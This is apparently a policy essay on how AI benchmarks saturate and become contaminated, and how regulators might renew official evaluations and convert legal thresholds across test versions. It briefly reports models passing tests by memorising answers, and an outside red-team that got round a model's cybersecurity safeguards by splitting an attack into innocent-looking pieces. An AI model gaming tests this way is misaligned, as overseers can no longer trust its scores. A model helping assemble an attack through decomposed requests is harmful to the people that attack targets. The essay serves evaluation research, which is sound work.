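OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests rejected correct fixes that didn't match a particular implementation. One such test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

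OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

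At about that time the benchmark looked saturated. Steel.dev's list has eight models from seven companies scoring between 79.0% and 80.6%, a difference of eight tasks. But on 7 April, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points above its predecessor. Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% in June. The plateau near 80% had been stagnation rather than saturation. A regulator who withdrew the test in February because it no longer separated the leading models would have withdrawn it just before it separated them again.

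It is harder to say what those 13 points measured. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were faulty. If none of those could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 that OpenAI considered faulty. It may have remembered some answers and correctly guessed other programmers' habits, and OpenAI may have judged some tasks too harshly. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities, the model's gains remained even after strict filtering for memorised answers, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

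Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "flawed", although Epoch had earlier put its error rate at only 5% to 10%. Epoch also found that models scored significantly higher after it improved its tools, software environment and token limits in February 2026. Some of the rise in scores on the benchmark may therefore come from better testing rather than more capable models.

SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, did not last either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the hidden tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks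 models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

### Why a score near the top says little

Suppose two models take a test with 500 tasks, and one scores 95% and the other 96%. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives standard errors of 0.97 percentage points for the first model and 0.88 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.3 points, which is larger than the observed difference of one point. The models would have to differ by about 2.6 points to meet the usual 95% confidence standard, and establishing a one-point difference would take about 3,300 tasks.

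Both models attempt the same tasks, so a statistician could remove some of the noise by comparing them task by task, but even that isn't enough here to show that one is better. In the most favourable case, the second model solves everything the first one does and five tasks more. If two equally good models disagreed on five tasks, the same model would solve all five about once in 16 times by chance.

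Faulty tasks make high scores even harder to interpret. If the hidden tests wrongly reject every correct fix for 20 of the 500 tasks, a perfect programmer scores 96%. A model that scores 97% must have passed at least five faulty tasks, perhaps because its training data included the answers. Near the ceiling, the model with the highest score may be the one that memorized the most answers.

### A sixteen-month review

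Under the FDA's targets, reviewing a change to a qualified tool takes at least 16 months, or 19 if the context of use changes, not counting the time between stages.

If OpenAI had applied to qualify SWE-bench Verified on the day it released the test, in August 2024, a nineteen-month review on the FDA's timetable would have ended in March 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI told people to stop using the test. If OpenAI had then immediately proposed SWE-Bench Pro as a modified version, the decision would have been due in July 2027, but OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in 2026.

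Starting the revision earlier would help less than it seems to, because the new version ages while officials review it. If nobody can change the tasks during the review, the new test comes into force with only part of its useful life left:

| Length of review | Useful life left if a test lasts 18 months | Useful life left if it lasts 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months | none | none |
| 16 months | 2 months | none |
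| 6 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 5 months |

If a review takes sixteen months and a test lasts eighteen, a regulator would need to approve a new version every two months and have about eight under review at once. This assumes that each new test is only as far ahead of the models as the last one was. Much harder tasks would last longer, but someone would have to write them, and at first every model might fail them.

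An AI regulator could work much faster than the FDA, because an automated test takes hours or days to run. METR had ten business days of access to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 22 September it had revised some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. Anthropic dropped the cybersecurity test CyberGym from its September system card because models had saturated it, and reported results on ExploitGym, which requires models to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

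These companies did not have to consult the public or convince a regulator, so the time they took is a rough lower limit on how long an official replacement would take. Three months seems plausible for replacing questions with harder ones of the same kind, but that schedule would be hard to meet if the regulator also needed a new human uplift study to learn what scores on the harder questions mean.

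Careful checking takes time too. Three developers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, and later reviewers still found more than 80 faulty ones. OpenAI used AI agents to help audit SWE-Bench Pro, and says such faults become easier to find as models improve. But its agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249, so a regulator that relied on agents alone might miss some.

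### Ruling out danger and certifying good conduct

If an outdated test stays in force, the harm depends on what officials use it for. Suppose a developer may skip a full human study if its model scores below 20% on a set of dangerous chemistry questions. Once every leading model scores 95%, none qualifies for the exemption. The test no longer provides any reassurance, but developers have to do the study or add safeguards, so the error is toward too much caution.

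Suppose a model needs 95% on a test of good conduct before hospitals can buy it. Once every model scores 99%, they all pass, including any with faults the test doesn't cover, so the saturated test gives hospitals unwarranted reassurance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows how a developer handles both kinds of test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On questions about virology images it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic took the cautious view that the model might significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and applied the corresponding protections.

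OpenAI did something similar in cybersecurity. After testing an upcoming model, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" abilities. It later classified the model, GPT-6 Astra, as critical and still released it broadly.

Anthropic was less automatically cautious when it assessed whether its model could take over AI research. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated research tasks, so it no longer ran those tasks. It still assessed the risk as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated. It relied mainly on its staff's experience that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing them. That judgement may well be right, and METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. But much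 of the remaining evidence was harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic had redacted many of its measures of how fast its research was progressing.

On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without its usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but they meant that a saturated test indicating higher risk did not lead to a more cautious conclusion.

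A saturated evaluation therefore leads to caution only if somebody has decided in advance what must follow a high score. A qualified evaluation's context of use could settle this by stating that a low score excuses a developer from further study but a high score does not. Anthropic has moved away from such fixed rules. Its February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the Mythos Preview system card.

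Even a test of dangerous ability can give false reassurance when people use it to compare models. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the hacking skills of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks, but those tests could show little of the difference. Some people also looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of the model. The same error could occur under the European code, which exempts "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation.

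As a measure of good conduct, Anthropic tests how often a model avoids helping with harmful requests. In the company's own chat application, four recent models did so between 98.54% and 99.54% of the time, so all four would easily pass an official mark of 95%. Without the application's instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and would narrowly fail, while three older models and Mythos 5 would pass. A context of use would have to specify which set-up counts.

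The test can still distinguish between the models, even though these scores look saturated. The margins of error in the chat application were no more than 0.14 points, and the lowest-scoring model gave harmful help about three times as often as the highest (1.46% of requests against 0.46%). A regulator loses this information by reducing such scores to a pass. Raising the pass mark to 99% would recover some of it without a new test.

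A test can't reveal a fault it doesn't check for, however high the mark. Fable 5.1's safeguards reached the top score on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, then spent about 74 hours trying to get round them. It never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, its testers split a task into innocent-looking pieces, had Fable 5.1 do some of them, and used a weaker model to help turn the results into an attack.

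### Tests without a top score

Some tests have no maximum score. In medicine, a patient taking the six-minute walk test can always walk a little farther, whereas many people with early Alzheimer's disease already have a perfect score on most items of the ADAS-Cog, a cognitive test. An AI test can also avoid a maximum by measuring how fast or how well a model does something, with no fixed number of right answers.

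In the NanoGPT Speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR gave Mythos 5.1 a version with a limited budget, and it did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The test could still separate strong models after Anthropic had given up on many of its older research tasks. But METR thought it plausible that developers had trained the models specifically for tasks like this one, a form of gaming that an open-ended scale does not prevent.

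METR also observed that current models are especially strong when they have a clear numerical goal and plenty of feedback. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at open-ended research and at reasoning about conceptual arguments, which are harder to score. Regulators who chose tests because their scores have no upper limit would therefore tend to measure what AI does best. Such tests might be acceptable for dangerous abilities, because they would exaggerate the danger, but they would be a bad way to decide whether a model had the judgement to work unsupervised.

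Evaluators can sometimes learn more from an existing test by scoring it differently, without changing the task. For a task in which models design RNA sequences, Anthropic used to report only the score of the best sequence from each attempt. It found that the median sequence's score separated recent models better, so it now reports both.

Another approach is to combine many tests on one scale, so that harder ones can extend it as the easier ones saturate. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index does this, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, fixed at 130. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, Opus 5 about 161 and Mythos 5 about 159. The scale has room for more than two years of progress, but it can't reliably rank those three models, since the margin of error for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158 to 169. It also depends on having tests that models have not yet saturated. Anthropic recalculates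 the whole scale whenever it adds new results, so a model's score can change slightly even though the model has not.

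## Can an official evaluation be renewed without losing comparability?

Suppose a regulation lets developers skip a full human study if their model scores below 20% on a chemistry test. If officials make the questions harder but keep the 20% threshold, a model that scored 30% on the old version might score 15% on the new one and become exempt, even though its ability hasn't changed. Europe had this problem once, when it replaced its car emissions test, and spent several years converting results, but an AI regulator might have it every few months.

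### Qualifying an ability instead of a test

A regulator could qualify an ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous chemical, and accept any test that measures it well enough, as the EMA accepts any suitable device for measuring stride velocity. This mainly addresses lock-in, because developers can switch to a better test without waiting for anyone to withdraw the old one.

The difficulty is showing that two tests measure the same ability, since benchmarks with similar names may measure different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a way to check this and applies it to 56 benchmarks. The method estimates each model's underlying ability from two benchmarks together, then tests whether that estimate predicts the model's answers to individual questions better than an estimate from one benchmark alone. If two chemistry tests measure the same ability, results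 on one should help predict results on the other.

A regulator would also need to check that scores on the tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, a law exam. Models that are good at chemistry tend to be good at most things, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate to some extent.

### Hiding and replacing questions

Hidden questions make it harder for developers to train toward a test, and replacing the questions regularly limits the damage when some leak. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark launched in 2024, collects new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can limit a model's score to problems published after its training data ended. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LiveCodeBench problems from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, which suggested that the earlier ones were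 in its training data.

LiveCodeBench gets its problems cheaply because contest organisers write them anyway. No regular contests produce questions about nerve agents, so a regulator would have to keep paying experts to write them. Fresh questions also vary in difficulty, so if a model scores 5 points lower in June than in May, the June questions may have been harder.

### Expiry dates, triggers and changes agreed in advance

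With an expiry date, a qualification would end after, say, a year unless someone showed that the test still worked. Anyone who wanted to keep the test would have to justify it, which nobody had to do for the FDA's general safety test.

Expiry dates create work even when a test is still good, and a good test for a rare danger could lapse because nobody would pay to renew it. The law would also have to state what happens after a test expires. If a low score had excused developers from a fuller study, the safe default would be to require that study until officials qualify another test.

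A trigger would start a review when scores bunched near the top. For example, officials could open a review whenever the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues reached 0.7. This would take little work, because a computer could recalculate the index whenever a new model appeared. But the trigger should not withdraw the test automatically, because scores can plateau temporarily, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. A trigger would also miss an outdated test that still spreads scores out, as it would have missed the Hamilton depression scale.

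A different remedy for the slow review of changes is to authorise them in advance, as the FDA already does for AI medical devices and Friends of Cancer Research want for biomarkers. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

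The plan might let an AI evaluation's owner replace 60 of its 100 questions every three months. It could specify the topics, the number of models that must take both versions, and the largest acceptable error in converting scores between versions. If a new version didn't meet those standards, the old one would stay in force until officials had reviewed the change.

Such a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. For example, a plan for a test made up of written questions would not allow a switch to tasks in which an AI agent uses laboratory software. Having a plan like this also gives the test's owner more influence over who passes, since the owner would write the questions and do the conversion.

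### Carrying a legal threshold across

To convert scores, statisticians need to know how much harder the new questions are. They can use item response theory, which comes from educational testing and places test takers and questions on a single scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for comparing AI systems across versions of a benchmark. In its simplest form, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

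ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is zero when the model has an even chance, and negative when the model is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the old chemistry test has 100 equally hard questions, and officials define their difficulty as zero. A model at the legal threshold gets 20% right, so its ability is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.39. The new version keeps 40 of the old questions and adds 60 harder ones. Officials give both versions to 25 models. Here are the results for three of them:

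| Model | Shared questions right (of 40) | New questions right (of 60) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 1.79 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 1.10 |
| C | 28 | 20 | 1.54 |

Across all 25 models, the average difference is 1.5, so the new questions have a difficulty of about 1.5 on the old scale.

A model exactly at the old threshold should still get 20% of the shared questions right, which is 8. On each new question, its log-odds of answering correctly are −1.39 − 1.5 = −2.89, or a 5.3% chance, so it should get about 3.2 of those right. Its expected total is 11.2 out of 100, so the 20% threshold on the old version becomes 11.2% on the new one.

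That figure has a margin of error because the difference in log-odds varies between models. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1, and the true value probably lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Repeating the calculation with those values gives thresholds of 11.8% and 10.6%. Officials who want to be cautious about excusing models from the study would choose 10.6%. The law should settle this choice in advance, or developers and officials will argue about it after every revision.

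An error in the conversion moves the threshold for every model, so the margin matters even though it looks small beside the ordinary luck in a test of this length. Luck could easily move the score of a model expected to get 11.2% up or down by six points, but it affects each model differently.

Conversion errors also accumulate. If the regulator replaced questions every three months for four years and linked each version only to the one before, the margin of error after 16 links would be about four times (√16) as wide as after one. A threshold meant to equal 20% on the original test could then equal anything from about 10% to 36%.

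Officials could avoid this build-up by keeping some old models near the threshold in ability and running them on every new version. But those models would fail nearly all of the harder questions, so those questions provide little information about ability near the threshold. In the example, the new version measures ability there about 30% less precisely than the old one. A regulator that makes a test harder in order to rank the best models would need to keep plenty of easy questions for the old rule.

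Most existing benchmarks were not designed to let scores on one be converted into scores on another. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found only six models with usable results on both MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. It estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple link takes 23 to 31 models tested on both benchmarks, even under favourable assumptions. The paper recommends choosing a panel of models in advance, from different families and across the range of scores.

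Researchers can link whole benchmarks when they have only average scores, but the results depend more on arbitrary choices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the results. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tries to correct for such duplication by measuring how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are. A regulator that ran its own test would have each model's answer to every question and could avoid the problem.

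### When the conversion goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the shared questions are as hard for the models as before. If developers have trained models on those questions, the models will score higher on them, and the calculation will overestimate how hard the new questions are.

Suppose hospitals can buy a chatbot only if it scores 90% on a test of recognising emergencies, and officials revise the test in the same way, with 40 shared questions and 60 harder ones. An accurate conversion would put the new pass mark at 76%. Now suppose all 25 models had trained on the shared questions, enough to raise a typical score on them from 50% to 70%. The same calculation would give a pass mark of only 64%, which would make the new test easier to pass for every model, including later ones.

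If only some questions had leaked, officials could spot the ones that had become easier relative to the rest and leave them out. This comparison would not detect a leak that affected all the questions about equally.

Hiding the shared questions helps, but developers can still train on imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that this happened to the foundation's first two benchmarks, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation's evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3, in which the model correctly used the benchmark's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt never mentioned it. This shows that the model knew the benchmark well, but not whether Google trained for it deliberately,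 which the foundation doesn't claim to know.

The conversion also fails if the new version measures something else. Suppose the 60 new chemistry questions require a model to search through documents. They might be 0.5 harder than the old ones for models trained to use search tools and 2.5 harder for the others. The average would still be 1.5, so officials would still calculate a threshold of 11.2%. But the equivalent of the old threshold would be about 16% for the first group and 9% for the second. Testing more models would make the officials' estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for both groups.

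An official evaluation could realistically lose comparability when it is renewed. MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its selection of questions, its answer options and the amount of reasoning it requires, so *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* does not treat the two as versions of one test. Even METR's revision of its own "time horizon" measure, which estimates how long a task AI models can complete, did not change every model's result by the same factor.

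### Car safety ratings that expire

Euro NCAP, which has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997, renews its tests on a fixed schedule, so nobody has to prove first that the old ones have failed. Under its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), the tests stay the same for three years at a time. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives 2026, 2029 and 2032 as the dates for new tests.

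The ratings also expire after six to nine years, because each lasts for the rest of its three-year period and the two periods after that. Every year, the manufacturer must confirm that the car's hardware and software have not changed, or that any changes keep its test scores within 10% of the originals and its star rating at least as high. An official AI result would need a similar rule about updates, since developers change their models far more often than carmakers change their cars.

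Euro NCAP dates each rating and sometimes retests an old model, but it doesn't convert old stars into new ones. Its *Fading Stars* (2017) reports that most of the recently facelifted cars it had retested fell to three stars, though the Toyota Yaris kept five. The Fiat Punto, on sale since 2005, became the first car to get no stars. It still protected passengers and pedestrians well enough for at least two, but it scored nothing for driver assistance and crash avoidance, and a car needs a minimum score in every area to get even one star.

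Without a conversion between old and new scores, people can't tell how much of a drop comes from changes to the test. Renault's electric Zoe got five stars in 2013, and a facelifted version got none in 2021. In Autocar's *Renault Zoe given zero stars in Euro NCAP safety tests*, Renault objected that the tests had changed five times and that an unchanged car could lose up to two stars each time. But Renault had also changed the car, and its new side airbag no longer protected the head. Running the 2013 car through the 2021 tests would have shown how much of the drop came from the tests and how much from the car.

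Euro NCAP can accept this because its stars do not decide whether a car may be sold. Cars have to pass separate legal crash tests, which change more slowly. An AI regulator could copy that arrangement by keeping a stable legal minimum and publishing a separate rating whose tests change every few months. The minimum would still need revising, but much less often.

Euro NCAP's latest revision has not yet produced more varied star ratings. In November 2025, shortly before the change, Euro NCAP (2025) gave 18 of 23 cars five stars. The 2026 tests are the biggest overhaul in over a decade, according to FIA Region I's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), and the first two cars to take them both got five stars. In September, Euro NCAP (2026) reported results for four more. Three got five stars, and the fourth got five only with an optional safety pack.

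That is a small number of cars, and carmakers may have submitted their best ones first. They also knew what the new tests would involve. This matters less for a crash test than for an exam, because a car built to pass a crash test usually protects people better. The percentage scores still leave room for improvement. With standard equipment, the four cars in September scored 86% to 92% for crash protection but only 58% to 79% for safe driving.

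### Successive versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation has renewed its benchmark at shorter and shorter intervals. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027.

The foundation compares each version with human performance, so it doesn't need to convert scores from one version to the next. Ten members of the public tried every game in ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation used only the games that at least two of them completed. A model's score on each level depends on how many moves it needs compared with a fairly efficient human player. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

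A legal threshold defined this way could still apply after the test changed. For example, a law could require a fuller study for any model at least half as good as a trained chemist, whatever the current questions were. But officials would have to recruit chemists for every revision, and the threshold would shift if one year's recruits were better than the previous year's. Even with untrained players, the foundation needed at least 1,350 attempts to cover the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3.

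All that work kept scores low for less than six months under one way of running the test. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best leading model scored 0.5%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% in a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning between moves as well as its notes. In the foundation's standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

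OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving GPT-5.6's reasoning and compressing long histories tripled the model's score. The gap has persisted in newer models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the alternative set-up, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. If a legal threshold were set at 75%, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would cross it only in the alternative set-up.

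The context of use would therefore have to specify the set-up. But the best set-up available to an attacker keeps improving. Each time officials updated theirs, they would have to run a panel of models with both the old and new set-ups and convert the threshold, as they would for new questions.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

A section of the US Code requires the FDA to publish the evidence for qualified drug tools. It protects confidential commercial information in drug applications but makes no exception for material that publication would spoil. Drug tools rarely need such an exception because, for example, reading the instructions for a six-minute walk test beforehand doesn't help patients walk farther. The questions in an AI evaluation would be part of the evidence for it, and once published, they could end up in any developer's training data.

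Keeping test tasks secret also makes their errors harder for outsiders to find. Reviewers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks and their hidden software tests. If an official test were secret, a developer could lose access to a market because of a wrong answer key that no outsider had seen.

Officials could publish part of the evidence. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results on individual questions, so that researchers can check how difficult each one is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Much of this checking needs only a table of which models got which questions right, without the wording. If weak models get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, its official answer may be mistaken. But the table can't show whether a question about pathogens tests the ability to make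 a weapon or knowledge of ordinary microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as an example of what outside reviewers should check, and reviewers need to see the test's design to check it.

Another option is to publish a sample of the test. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the foundation guards the rest more closely. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so that practising on the public games would help less. This also makes the public games a poor guide to the quality of the hidden ones. A more representative sample would help critics assess the test, but it would also help developers train for it.

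A government institute could instead keep the questions secret, run the test itself and publish each version after retiring it. The institute would know that outsiders would eventually see everything. This seems the most promising compromise for ordinary abilities, such as recognising a medical emergency, but it has several problems.

Publication would come after the decisions that relied on the test. If critics found in 2029 that a tenth of the 2027 questions were faulty, a developer that had narrowly failed would already have lost two years of sales. The institute could let developers appeal before publication and have an independent expert read the disputed questions in confidence.

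Retiring old questions also conflicts with linking, because the institute needs to reuse some of them to set the scale for the new version and can't publish those yet. In the chemistry example, it could release only 60 of the 100 old questions. Developers could also use retired questions to generate imitations, which might weaken the next version.

Some questions could never be published. Tasks that accurately measured whether a model could help make a chemical weapon might themselves help someone make one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even replicating a developer's tests may be infeasible when the methods reveal dangerous information or company secrets. For such tests, the public would have to rely on reviewers with security clearance. Those reviewers should at least be independent of the institute. Otherwise the same officials would write the questions, mark the answers and judge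 complaints about both.
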